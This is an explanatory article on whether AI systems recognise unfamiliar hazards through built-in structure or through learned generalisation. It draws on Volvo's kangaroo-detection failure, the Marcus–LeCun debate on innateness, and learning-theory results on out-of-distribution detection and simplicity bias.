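# Innate structure and learned generalisation in how AI systems recognise unseen hazards

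## What innate structure, learned generalisation and unseen hazards mean

An AI system that learns does so from a limited set of examples, and people then use it in situations the examples left out, some of them dangerous. A *hazard* is any input or situation in which an ordinary response would cause serious harm. Research on unseen hazards examines whether such a system notices and avoids the danger, and where that ability comes from. One source is *innate structure*, which is whatever shapes the system's behaviour before it learns from its own experience. The other is *learned generalisation*, which is correct behaviour on new inputs that comes from patterns in the training data. Collecting more data does not solve the problem. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) point out in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that real life always contains rare cases that no data set covers,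 and that it keeps changing after data collection stops.

Volvo's system for detecting large animals on the road had trouble with kangaroos in Australia. The Swedish carmaker had built it because drivers in Sweden hit a moose about 20 times a day, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017). The Drive, a motoring site, explained that the software gauged an animal's distance from the spot where it appeared to be standing, but a hopping kangaroo is often off the ground. Moose stay more or less level with the road, so the Swedish tests had not exposed the weakness.

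Simple camera geometry shows roughly how large the error could be. If a camera with focal length *f* sits at height *h* above a flat road, a point on the road at distance *d* appears *fh/d* below the horizon in the image. Software can measure this drop, *y*, and calculate the distance as *d = fh/y*. When the animal's feet rise to a height *z*, the drop shrinks to *f(h − z)/d*, and the same formula gives a distance of *dh/(h − z)*. With the camera at 1.3 metres and the kangaroo 30 metres away, a half-metre hop increases the estimate to about 49 metres, and it returns to 30 on landing. Volvo's software was surely more complicated, but this matches the reported symptom of an animal that seemed to rush towards the car and away again.

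The system also had difficulty identifying kangaroos. Mogg reported in Digital Trends that Volvo attributed this to the distinctly different shapes a kangaroo makes when it sits, stands and moves. It is unclear from the press accounts how much of the system Volvo's engineers wrote by hand and how much it learned from examples. But the distance fault came from an assumption about how animals move, which more footage of Swedish moose would not have changed.

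### Forms of innate structure

"Innate" has no single agreed meaning, even in biology. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, cites a count of more than two dozen uses and chooses "acquired independently of learning". The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, uses the simpler "not learned". In a machine, innate structure can be an architecture, a fixed rule, a built-in reward or a set of inherited weights.

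*Architecture* is the layout of a network, which its designers choose before training starts. Convolution is the standard example. In a plain, fully connected layer, every pixel has its own weight (an adjustable connection strength) for every unit it feeds, so a 100-by-100-pixel image feeding 10,000 units needs 100 million weights. A convolutional layer slides one small filter across the image, reusing the same weights at every position, perhaps nine of them in a three-by-three square. A filter that has learned to respond to antlers on the left of the picture therefore responds to them on the right as well. Abigail See (2018), who moderated a Stanford discussion on the subject, calls this an innate prior, meaning that the designer has assumed, before the network processes any data, that an object is the same object wherever it appears. The assumption helps a network recognise a moose in an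 unexpected part of the frame, but not an animal it hasn't learned to recognise, such as a kangaroo.

*Fixed rules* are instructions that training cannot alter. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed in 2025 that robots should have rules such as "Don't run people over". According to The Decoder, he considers such rules the machine equivalent of instincts. But if a robot learned to detect people from examples and fails to detect someone in a carnival costume, the rule won't be triggered.

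*Built-in rewards* set what the system tries to get or avoid and leave it to learn how. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes LeCun's design for an autonomous agent, which contains an "intrinsic cost" that training cannot change. It computes immediate discomfort, for example from damage to the agent. A trainable module, the critic, predicts future values of that cost. The intrinsic cost registers damage as it happens, but to foresee damage from an unfamiliar hazard, the agent relies on the critic and its model of the world, both of which learn.

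*Inherited weights* are connection strengths that a system carries over from an earlier process. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gives the example of a network that learned to classify elephants and giraffes and then serves as the starting point for one that distinguishes trees or cars.

### Inductive bias

All of these forms contribute to a system's *inductive bias*, the explicit or implicit assumptions a learner uses to choose among the many rules that fit its data. Zador illustrates why a learner needs such a bias with a school puzzle that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10. But the formula 2*n* + (4/3)(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4) gives the same first four numbers, because the long product is zero for each of them, and then gives 42. Changing the fraction can make the fifth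 number anything. The four numbers fit all of these formulas equally well, so anyone who answers 10 is relying on a prior preference for simple rules.

Every learner has to make assumptions to generalise beyond its training data, a point that the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory make precise, but different learners make different assumptions. Marcus quotes examples from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos: neural networks assume that a small change in the input should make a small change in the output, instance-based methods assume that similar cases deserve similar answers, and graphical models assume that certain variables are independent of each other once others are known. A learner that works by similarity will treat an unfamiliar hazard like the most similar thing it knows, so it may respond well if that thing is a moose but ignore the hazard if it is a shadow.

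### Three grades of novelty

Researchers call an input *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a different source or population than the training data, and *in-distribution* otherwise. The label covers a great deal that is harmless, such as a car with a Christmas tree on its roof, and it lumps together hazards that differ greatly in difficulty. A finer scale has three grades:

- *A known hazard in a new setting.* Training included moose, always on forest roads, and the car now meets one in a supermarket car park. The danger is familiar and only the scene has changed.
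- *A new kind of hazard.* Training included moose and deer but no kangaroos. A kangaroo is still a large furry animal that jumps out in front of cars, so resemblance gives the system something to work with.
- *A hazard unlike any in training.* Every danger in training was a solid object that the car might hit. Now a live power cable lies across a wet road, and the thing it most resembles is a harmless seam of tar.

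Judging the cable by resemblance gives the wrong answer. A system that stops for the cable must be relying on something else, whether a rule, a general tendency towards caution, or knowledge about electricity from outside its driving data.

A hazard's grade depends on the particular training set. For a car that learned to drive in Canberra, the moose would be the new kind. Resemblance is also a matter of degree, so people can disagree about whether a hazard is a new kind or unlike any before. Researchers usually study this with a *held-out test*, in which they keep certain cases, or whole kinds of case, out of training and then test the system on them. It is easy to leave out all the car parks or all the kangaroos. It is much harder to arrange a fair test with a hazard unlike any in training, because the experimenter has to know that nothing in the data resembles it in a way that would help.

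### Noticing, recognising and responding

"Coping with an unseen hazard" can mean several things, and a system may do one without the others. *Novelty detection* is noticing that an input is unfamiliar. *Hazard recognition* is representing or stating that the input is dangerous. *Hazard response* is acting to avoid the harm.

Most unfamiliar things are safe, and many dangerous things are familiar, so novelty detection is at best a rough substitute for recognising hazards. A car that stopped for every unfamiliar shape would stop for a kangaroo, but also for a harmless Christmas tree. A detector's *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. A detection rate reported without it means little, because a detector that flags everything catches every hazard.

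Dupoux and colleagues draw a similar distinction for animals, between "epistemic" signals, such as novelty and prediction error, and the output of pre-wired detectors for particular things, such as heights or looming objects. They treat the actions that follow separately. Prediction error rises at any surprise, pleasant or not. A looming detector responds to a pattern that has usually meant danger, and it can fire at an object the animal has never met.

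Recognising a hazard does not guarantee the right response. A car may correctly label the shape ahead as an animal and still brake too late because its distance estimate is wrong. A language model may describe a request as dangerous when asked about it directly, then carry out the same request in the middle of a longer task. Some developers assign recognition and response to separate systems. A *guard model*, which is a separate classifier, screens the main model's inputs or outputs for harm, and other software blocks whatever it flags. A system can also respond well to a hazard it has not recognised. For example, a vehicle that slows down whenever its sensors return nonsense may avoid a collision without any representation of what it was about to hit.

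### How much to build in

Buckner traces the dispute over what to build into AI systems back through Locke and Hume. He finds that both camps agree that a mind needs innate structure and that it learns most of its concepts. They disagree about how many innate parts there should be and how specialised those parts should be. His example of a specialised part is a module that only flies can trigger and that controls only the darting of a tongue, while his example of a general one is a memory that can store anything. For hazards, a specialised part might be a snake detector, and a general one might be a rule to slow down whenever predictions start to fail.

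Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, wants more built into AI systems than researchers usually allow. He describes cognition as a function of innate algorithms, innate formats for representing information, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have no innate knowledge or formats and only minimal innate algorithms. His test case is DeepMind's family of game-playing programs, above all AlphaGo Zero, which its makers described as learning Go "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Marcus lists what the programmers supplied and the program did not learn: the rules, the board, convolutional layers, a sampling procedure, and a search method. The sampling procedure exploits the symmetries of a Go board under rotation and reflection, and the programmers left it out of the chess version because chess lacks those symmetries. The most important to him is the search method,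 Monte Carlo tree search, which explores branching sequences of moves and countermoves and keeps statistics on how each branch turns out.

Marcus's argument convincingly corrects the phrase "tabula rasa", though DeepMind's paper did acknowledge supplying the basic rules. It is weaker evidence that innate structure explains AlphaGo Zero's success. Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier Atari system, which had no game rules or tree search, and supposes that the Atari system would have failed at Go. He even suspects that DeepMind tried it and did not report the result, but this is a guess. He concedes that the positive half of his argument is weaker, because he knew of no systematic search for the kinds of innate knowledge that help across many tasks.

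His own candidates, ten in all, are:

- representations of objects
- structured, algebraic representations
- operations over variables
- the distinction between a type and its individual instances
- a capacity to represent sets, locations, paths, trajectories, obstacles and enduring individuals
- a way to represent what an object allows one to do with it
- contiguity in space and time
- causality
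- translational invariance, the property that convolution provides
- a capacity for cost-benefit analysis

He later regretted leaving time off the list. The list has no danger detector, although obstacles, trajectories and causality are useful for working out that something is about to go wrong. He addresses danger through the example of a baby ibex on a cliff. It could in principle learn about falling from experience, but its first mistake might kill it, so it does better with a small set of inborn expectations. The same holds for any machine whose mistakes have serious consequences.

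When the moderator pressed LeCun in his October 2017 debate with Marcus, he said that none of the ten needed to be innate. He explained his reasons more fully at the Stanford discussion in February 2018. In See's summary, he saw structure as a "necessary evil", because every structural choice makes an assumption that is wrong for some of the data and may soon be out of date. He guessed that even convolutional networks, his best-known contribution, might be obsolete in ten years. He thought a similar network without the constraints would work just as well if trained for longer. As biological evidence, he said that the brain has no innate convolution yet learns the same kinds of edge detectors as convolutional networks.

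Volvo's problem with kangaroos fits this view, since a built-in assumption that was right for moose turned out to be wrong for kangaroos. Marcus has a good reply in LeCun's own early work, which in 1989 presented convolution as a case of generalisation improving as designers build in more knowledge. And "after longer training" is a bigger concession for hazards than for ordinary objects, because extra examples of a rare accident, unlike extra pictures of cats, may not exist.

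LeCun proposes to get around the shortage with a learned model of how the world works. Meta AI illustrates the idea with a teenager who has never driven on snow but knows that snow is slippery and that driving too aggressively on it can cause a skid. The teenager needs neither an innate fear of snow nor a crash to know this. If machines can acquire such background knowledge largely by watching, they will be able to predict many new hazards. In 2022 this was a research plan, and Meta AI said that training such a model might be the main challenge for AI in the coming decades.

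LeCun also accepts more innate structure for goals than for knowledge. The intrinsic cost in his design is hard-wired, as are the guardrails he proposed in 2025. His 2026 paper with Dupoux and Malik goes further. It accepts that no animal starts with a randomly connected brain, and proposes a fixed controller that decides when a system should explore, plan or act. An outer loop, modelled on evolution, would set that controller and the starting state of the learning parts by running millions of simulated lifetimes and scoring each one. People would supply only the environments and the scoring function. The paper calls this a blueprint. An essay on the 2022 design, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that the intrinsic cost plays roughly the role of innate drives such as the badness of pain, and that the design does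 not solve the hard technical problem of specifying it.

Christopher Manning, a Stanford professor who works on language, called structure a "necessary good" in a 2018 discussion with LeCun. It lets a system learn more from less data and at a higher level of abstraction. Without it, he argued, huge data sets reward systems that do "glorified nearest neighbor learning", which amounts to matching each new case to the closest old one. If he is right, such a system would do well on a moose in a new place, less well on a kangaroo, and badly on the power cable. Manning wanted designers to supply "primitives and scaffolding" and let learning do the rest, without going back to hand-written grammars. He admitted that choosing the right structure is hard in practice. Language is recursive, with phrases nested inside phrases, yet networks with recursion built in had produced mixed results, while a largely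 unstructured network had done surprisingly well at parsing sentences, a highly recursive task. LeCun replied that a good enough unsupervised learner, one that needs no labelled examples, would find such structure for itself. Manning thought that building such a learner requires the structure in the first place.

Zador argues that evolution supplies most of the structure behind animal behaviour, and that learning within a lifetime fills in the details. In his view, animals have too little time to learn most of what they do, whether from labelled examples or by some undiscovered method. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider can hunt from the start. Mice react defensively to looming shapes and rats avoid the smell of fox urine, both without being taught. Young deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows of their own.

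The genome is too small, however, to list every connection in the brain. Zador puts the human brain at about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ in all. Naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits (log₂ 10¹¹), so the whole list would take at least 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters at two bits each, which is about 600,000 times too little. It must therefore encode compact rules for growing a brain. Zador suggests that this "genomic bottleneck" favours rules that generalise well, and researchers have since tested the idea in artificial networks.

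By his own argument, innate behaviour is useful when each generation faces the same problems, but a mixture with more learning can do better when conditions change within a lifetime. An animal may evolve a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit grows. Aerial predators have threatened mice for a very long time, whereas a danger that appeared last year has had no chance to shape an animal's genome. An inborn response will cover the new danger only if it happens to share a feature, such as rapid looming, with the old ones.

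Another objection is that natural selection extracted what a species inherits from data. Zador accepts this. He describes evolution as a slow way of picking up statistical regularities and suggests, half seriously, that the training of artificial networks might as well be called "supervised evolution". Marcus, who agrees with Zador on most of this, rejects the objection. He argues that if evolution counts as learning, so does every change over time, including the formation of rocks. He sees evolution as a way of producing machinery that already contains knowledge.

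### Does pretraining count as innate?

That dispute might have remained one about words if AI developers had not adopted a two-stage method of training. In *pretraining*, a network learns from a large and varied body of data. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next fragment of text across much of the internet. In *fine-tuning*, developers train the same network further on narrower data, for example to make it refuse dangerous requests. When fine-tuning begins, the network already has a vast number of weights, which were learned from data but are inherited relative to fine-tuning. These weights will affect everything the network learns next.

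Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, leans towards the inheritance reading. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described pretraining as "crappy evolution". A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, he said, so the ability must be there before any learning takes place. Developers cannot rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate internet text, which gives them a starting point with a lot of knowledge and intelligence built in. On this reading, a fine-tuned model that avoids a danger its safety training never covered may have inherited that ability from pretraining, much as a mouse inherits its reaction to a looming shape from its ancestors.

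Patel disagreed, arguing that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. DNA cannot store the strength of every connection in a brain, whereas all of a pretrained network's weights carry over when it is reused. Zador had earlier drawn the same contrast between genomes and the reuse of trained networks. On this reading, pretraining is a form of learning, so a model's good behaviour around a danger is learned generalisation, or perhaps just recall of a web page about that danger.

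Karpathy granted that Patel had a point, and answered that pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds general procedures, such as the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. He would gladly lose some of the facts, because he suspects that models rely on them too much and do poorly when they go beyond what is on the internet. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the head of Anthropic said that pretraining sits somewhere between human evolution and human learning, because language models begin as random weights while a human brain begins with regions already connected to their inputs and outputs.

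How new we consider a hazard also depends on which reading we choose. Suppose developers leave every mention of a certain poison out of a model's safety training, and the model still refuses to help someone make it. The poison is a new kind of hazard relative to the fine-tuning data, but it could be a known hazard in a new setting relative to the pretraining data, which may include toxicology textbooks and news reports of poisonings.

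## What learning theory says about recognising the unfamiliar

However one classifies pretraining, a system that meets a hazard missing from all of its training must rely on its assumptions. The no-free-lunch theorems show why, and the simplest of them can be proved just by counting. Suppose a car's software describes every object on the road by three yes/no features: large, moving and furry. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible inputs. The training data label six of them as safe or dangerous. They leave out large, still, furry objects, such as a moose lying down, and small, still, non-furry ones, such as a power cable.

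Four ways of labelling all eight inputs agree with the training data, because each of the two missing inputs, the resting moose and the cable, can be either safe or dangerous. Whatever the software predicts for these two, it gets both right in one labelling, one right in two labellings, and neither right in the fourth. Its average accuracy on them across the four labellings is therefore 50%, the same as random guessing.

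Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the general formula. With *n* possible inputs, *k* possible labels and *m* inputs already labelled, *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ labellings remain, and each possible label for an unseen input appears in 1/*k* of them. More data doesn't change that fraction. Twenty yes/no features give 1,048,576 inputs, and a learner with correct labels for a million of them is still at chance on each of the others, if all remaining labellings count equally.

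Experience with earlier problems cannot by itself tell a learner which assumptions to make, because learning what kind of problem to expect is itself a learning problem, and the same count applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues extend the point to evolution with a toy model in which each creature in a large population has a fixed rule from birth. Each day brings one input, which kills every creature whose rule gives the wrong answer. After three days, all the survivors have rules that fit the first three inputs. If every possible rule was equally common at the start, the survivors do no better than chance on day four. They do better only if suitable rules were already more common in the starting population. So if evolution supplies animals with their useful biases, as Zador argues, evolution must itself start from a bias. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that this bias is physical, since molecules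 fall into simple arrangements more often than complicated ones.

Learning can still work in practice, because the count gives equal weight to every labelling, including the vast majority in which danger follows no pattern, whereas danger on real roads does follow patterns. But the count does rule out a learner that copes with unseen hazards using its data alone.

### Defining the detection problem

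A system that can't tell whether an unfamiliar object is dangerous might still notice that it is unfamiliar and slow down. Detecting unfamiliarity looks easier than detecting danger. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examine when a machine can learn to do it.

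Their setting has two sources of inputs, an in-distribution source *D*ᵢₙ and an out-of-distribution source *D*ₒᵤₜ. The training sample comes only from *D*ᵢₙ. At test time, each input comes from *D*ₒᵤₜ with probability *α* and from *D*ᵢₙ otherwise, which makes the test data a mixture, (1 − *α*)*D*ᵢₙ + *αD*ₒᵤₜ. The detector accepts or flags each input. Its *risk* is its probability of error:

*R* = (1 − *α*)*R*ᵢₙ + *αR*ₒᵤₜ

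Here *R*ᵢₙ is the chance that the detector flags an in-distribution input, and *R*ₒᵤₜ is the chance that it accepts an OOD one. Suppose one input in ten is OOD, and a detector flags 5% of in-distribution inputs and accepts 20% of OOD ones. Its risk is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.065. A detector that accepts every input has a risk of only 0.1, even though it catches no OOD inputs.

This definition does not include harm. If training included moose, accepting a charging moose counts as a success, and missing the live cable is penalised no more than missing a Christmas tree. So these theorems are about novelty detection, not hazard recognition. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest letting the penalty vary with where an OOD input lies, but they mean it to reflect how hard the input is to classify rather than how much damage it could do.

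The last part of the setup is a list of the situations the detector might face, each a pair of sources called a *domain*. The designer knows the list but not which domain on it is the real one. Fang and colleagues call detection *learnable* if, as the training sample grows, some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest risk that any rule available to it could achieve. For a sample of size *n*, the expected gap between the two risks must be at most *ε*(*n*), which shrinks to zero as *n* grows and must be the same for every domain on the list.

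### When detection is impossible

Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable if the list contains every possible domain, except in the trivial case where the algorithm has only one way of accepting and flagging inputs. The cause is overlap, meaning inputs that both sources can produce. For example, a live cable and a seam of tar may give a camera the same pixels at a distance.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the two sources are identical. If OOD inputs are rare, the best policy is to accept everything, which has a risk of *α*. If they are common, the best policy is to flag everything, which has a risk of 1 − *α*. But the training sample comes from *D*ᵢₙ alone and contains no information about *α*, so an algorithm does the same thing in both cases and falls short of the best policy in at least one. Garov and Chaudhuri note that detection can sometimes be learnable despite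 overlap if the designer knows *α* beforehand. Learnable here means only that an algorithm can get close to the best available risk, which may still be high.

Suppose then that the sources never overlap, so that a perfect detector exists. A source's *support* is the region where it can produce inputs, so this is called the assumption of *disjoint supports*. Fang and colleagues show that it is often not enough. Their result concerns detectors whose set of available rules has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the size of the largest group of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, where training and test data share a source, a finite VC dimension guarantees that a learner will come close to the best rule in its set, but this guarantee does not carry over to OOD detection. The theorem has two further mild conditions, which are that every input is flagged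 by at least one available rule and that there is no limit to how many inputs a rule may accept.

Garov and Chaudhuri remove the restriction on the rules altogether, and detection still fails. Their proof starts with familiar inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, where any finite sample leaves gaps. The familiar source may skip one tiny interval, and the OOD source may produce a single point inside it, but the sample can't show whether such an interval exists, or where. A detector that accepts inputs in the gaps may accept that point, while one that flags them will flag nearly every new familiar input. For any learning method, there is some domain with disjoint supports where its expected risk is at least *α*(1 − *α*). When one input in ten is OOD, this bound is 0.09, barely below the 0.1 risk of a detector that accepts everything. The same construction disproved a conjecture from Fang and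 colleagues' earlier conference paper, which had proposed a more hopeful condition for learnability.

Researchers often score detectors by AUC, the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a random OOD one. AUC doesn't depend on *α*, but Fang and colleagues prove similar impossibility results for it.

### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Detection becomes learnable when the designer can shorten the list of possible domains. The simplest case has disjoint supports and a finite number of possible inputs. With enough samples, a learner sees nearly everything the familiar source produces and can flag the rest. Fang and colleagues prove that for standard fully connected networks, and for several common ways of scoring familiarity, detection with disjoint supports is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite, provided the network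 is large enough. Digital images satisfy this condition, but the number of possible 100 by 100 pixel greyscale images with 256 shades has about 24,000 digits. A guarantee that relies on seeing nearly all the familiar ones is therefore of little use to a carmaker.

Fang and colleagues also identify conditions that don't require such a census. If only finitely many familiar sources are possible and the inputs lie in a bounded region, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar source, a single rule comes close to the lowest possible values of both *R*ᵢₙ and *R*ₒᵤₜ, whichever OOD source accompanies that familiar source. Another route is to assume that the two sources together cover the whole input space without gaps or spikes, so that any region without familiar inputs must belong to the OOD source. This also needs a perfect rule to be available and the set of rules to be limited.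 They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri separate two things that "learnable" could mean. Under *uniform* learnability, a designer who picks a tolerable error and a level of confidence can calculate in advance a number of samples that is enough for every domain on the list. Under *non-uniform* learnability, the algorithm always stops eventually and reaches the same accuracy, but the number of samples depends on the domain and may have no upper limit across the list. This is their main set of results:

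| Assumption about the sources | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance *τ* apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs fit in a region of known size; otherwise no |
| Disjoint supports, and one source has a density that changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs fit in a region of known size; otherwise no |
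| Disjoint supports, and the familiar support is convex (it has no holes or dents) | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| As in the row above, and the familiar source has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions, even in a region of known size |

The smoothness condition works much like a minimum distance. Garov and Chaudhuri require the density *f* of one source to satisfy |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *C*|*x* − *y*|^*γ* for known constants *C* and *γ*, which limits how fast the density can change. If the OOD source has zero density at a familiar point, its density must stay low nearby, so accepting inputs in a small area around that point means accepting few OOD inputs.

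Convexity helps less in two dimensions than on a line. On a line, the learner can accept everything between its smallest and largest samples. In two dimensions, nearly all the familiar inputs might lie on the edge of a circle. The natural detector joins the samples into a polygon and accepts whatever is inside, but the polygon touches the circle only at its corners, so the detector flags almost every new input from the edge. Requiring the inputs to have a probability density excludes this case, because they then can't be concentrated on a curve. But nearly all of them can still lie arbitrarily close to the edge, so no fixed number of samples is enough for every density.

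Most of the failures in the last column follow from Garov and Chaudhuri's own no-free-lunch theorem. It applies to lists of domains so rich that they can split arbitrarily large sets of inputs into familiar and OOD in every possible way. Suppose there are 300 inputs, 200 familiar and 100 OOD, and a learner has seen 100 different training examples. Half of the 200 unseen inputs are familiar and half are OOD, and the learner cannot tell from its sample which are which. If it flags all the unseen inputs, it flags half of the familiar traffic, assuming all familiar inputs are equally likely, and its risk is (1 − *α*)/2. If it accepts them, it misses every OOD input and its risk is *α*. No method can guarantee a risk below the smaller of these two figures. When one input in ten is OOD, the smaller figure is 0.1, the same as the risk with no detector.

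### A detector that takes no chances

Garov and Chaudhuri also describe a maximally cautious detector. It checks every domain on the list that could have produced its training sample, and accepts a point only if no OOD source in those domains could produce it. As long as the real domain is on the list, this detector never accepts an OOD input, so its only mistakes are flagging familiar inputs.

When the supports are more than a known distance *τ* apart, a simplified version of this procedure accepts any point within *τ* of a training sample and flags everything else. Suppose the detector measures only an object's length, and the training sample contains objects 2.0, 2.3 and 3.1 metres long. The designer assumes that OOD lengths are always more than 0.5 metres from familiar ones. The detector accepts lengths of 1.5 to 2.5, 1.8 to 2.8 and 2.6 to 3.6 metres, which join into a single range from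 1.5 to 3.6 metres. It flags an object 4.0 metres long.

If the designer instead assumes a distance of 1.0 metre, the accepted range grows to between 1.0 and 4.1 metres, and the detector accepts the 4.0-metre object. The training sample hasn't changed, so the new result comes entirely from the assumption. More samples would fill in the familiar range, but they couldn't show which distance is correct, because they all come from the familiar source. In a detector like this one, *τ* is innate structure, and if the designer sets it too high, the guarantee fails without any sign in the training data.

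The guarantee can also require many more samples as the number of measurements grows. To prove uniform learnability, Garov and Chaudhuri divide the space into small cells and require enough samples to hit every cell that matters. With *n* measurements and a familiar region of diameter *R*, the number of cells can reach (2√*n* · *R*/*τ*)ⁿ. For *R* = 10 and *τ* = 0.5, that is 40 cells with one measurement and about 10²¹ with ten. These counts are upper limits, and real data may fill a tiny part of the space, but a camera image contains thousands of measurements.

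Many practical detectors therefore measure distance between a trained network's internal representations of the images, where familiar and OOD inputs may be further apart than in raw pixels. The distance then depends partly on what the network has learned. Whether a kangaroo ends up far from the moose depends on which features the network needed to recognise moose.

Fang and colleagues call detection *far-OOD* when the two sources are at least some minimum distance apart, as with handwritten digits and photographs of animals. *Near-OOD* detection is for sources with similar content or style, such as two collections of small photographs showing different kinds of object. Far-OOD detection is learnable under suitable conditions, but they call the feasibility of near-OOD detection an open question. Garov and Chaudhuri's smoothness results answer part of it. A hazard unlike any in training is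 not necessarily far-OOD. For example, the power cable looks so much like tar that a detector relying on distance may well accept it.

All these impossibility results concern the worst case. A learnability theorem has to hold even if an adversary who knows the algorithm picks the domain on which it does worst. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that nobody picks benchmark tests this way, and suspect that an average-case theory would give more favourable results. They admit that their positive results don't explain why detectors do well on so many benchmarks. Road hazards probably fall between the average and worst cases, since roads aren't adversaries but the accidents that matter are hardly average. In computer security, attackers do look for the input that a detector handles worst.

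### When simplicity helps and when it hurts

A designer who sets a minimum distance makes that assumption openly. Neural networks also have a *simplicity bias* that nobody deliberately put there. They tend to settle on simple functions among the many that fit the training data. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) use the theory of data compression to predict when this bias helps and when it hurts after a shift in the data.

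One way to send the labels of *N* images in few bits to someone who already has the images is to send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by corrections where the rule does badly. Leaving out a number of bits that is the same for every rule, the expected total is *L* + *N* × *D*, where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and *D* is the average number of extra bits per label needed because its predictions are imperfect. Marty and colleagues propose that networks behave as if they were choosing the rule with the lowest total. When *N* is small, the total depends mostly on *L*, which favours simple rules. As *N* grows, accuracy matters more.

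Take a car that is learning to recognise moose, with three rules available and these invented costs:

| Rule | Bits to describe it (*L*) | Extra bits per example (*D*) | Cheapest with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forest background means moose | 100 | 0.5 | fewer than 2,250 examples |
| A certain body shape means moose | 1,000 | 0.1 | 2,250 to 50,000 examples |
| Body shape, adjusted for the particular road | 5,000 | 0.02 | more than 50,000 examples |

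Only the middle rule is sure to work in a supermarket car park. Simplicity bias hurts when there is too little data, because it favours the forest shortcut. With a moderate amount of data, it helps by keeping the network from learning the peculiarities of individual roads. Beyond 50,000 examples, those peculiarities improve predictions enough to justify a more complex rule, so more data from the same roads may make the car do worse on a road it has never seen.

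Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to judge whether handwritten digits were smaller or greater than 5. Besides the digit's shape, each image had a colour that was an easy but unreliable clue to the answer, and a watermark in the last column of pixels that was a very good clue but took a lot of memorising. The researchers trained networks on samples of different sizes and tested which clue each network relied on. The theory predicted the sample sizes at which networks would switch from colour to shape, or from shape to watermark, and its predictions correlated at 0.976 with the observed switching points. Networks switched away from colour at smaller sample sizes when the researchers made it less reliable, and kept using shape up to larger sample sizes when they added more watermark patterns.

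This is good evidence for the theory, but the setting was built to suit it. The three clues were separate by design, whereas a real animal's features overlap and interact. The researchers also estimated a rule's complexity from how quickly a network learns it, so the experiment mostly shows that networks tend to use rules that are easy for them to learn. The images had only the mildest kind of novelty, familiar digits with altered clues, and showed nothing dangerous. The researchers did not change the bias itself, as others have done by altering the networks.

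The theory suggests how pretraining might help with hazards. A network that has learned to represent animal shapes needs fewer additional bits to describe a rule about them, so it can learn the robust rule from less data. But pretraining could also reduce the bits needed to describe a complicated rule about individual roads. It may therefore lower both the amount of data at which a network becomes robust and the amount at which it stops being robust.

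### The dispute over justifying simplicity

Networks may cope with new inputs because they prefer simple rules, but that would not explain why simple rules should be right. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that no known theorem explains this for the kind of simplicity researchers now invoke.

Classical learning theory justifies a preference for simple *classes* of rules. A class is simple if it can't fit arbitrary data, as with straight lines compared with polynomials of any degree. A learner limited to a simple class will probably do about as well on new inputs as it did in training, even if the world isn't simple. The proof assumes that the new inputs come from the same source as the training data, so it offers no protection against out-of-distribution hazards. The theory also doesn't determine which simple class to choose. Ebtekar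 and colleagues give an example in a number system with 19 elements, where the 361 straight lines form one class and 361 cubic curves that share their two leading terms form another. The two classes are the same size and have the same guarantee, but they lead to different predictions.

Modern networks don't fit the classical account. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Zhang and others in which networks that did well on ordinary images could also fit randomly assigned labels almost perfectly, so the class of rules they can learn is far from simple. Researchers have responded by proposing that networks tend to learn simple *individual* rules among all those that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the simplicity of an individual rule depends on the language used to describe it, since a change of language can make a short rule long. The curves sin(*αx*) have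 just one adjustable number, yet as a class their VC dimension is infinite. Without a theorem that links individual simplicity to success, they argue, an appeal to simplicity rests on an unstated, substantive assumption about the world or the data. They consider several defences of that assumption, including that the world is simple, that people collect and organise data in ways that create simple patterns, and that the assumption holds only in particular fields such as image recognition, but they think the matter is unsettled.

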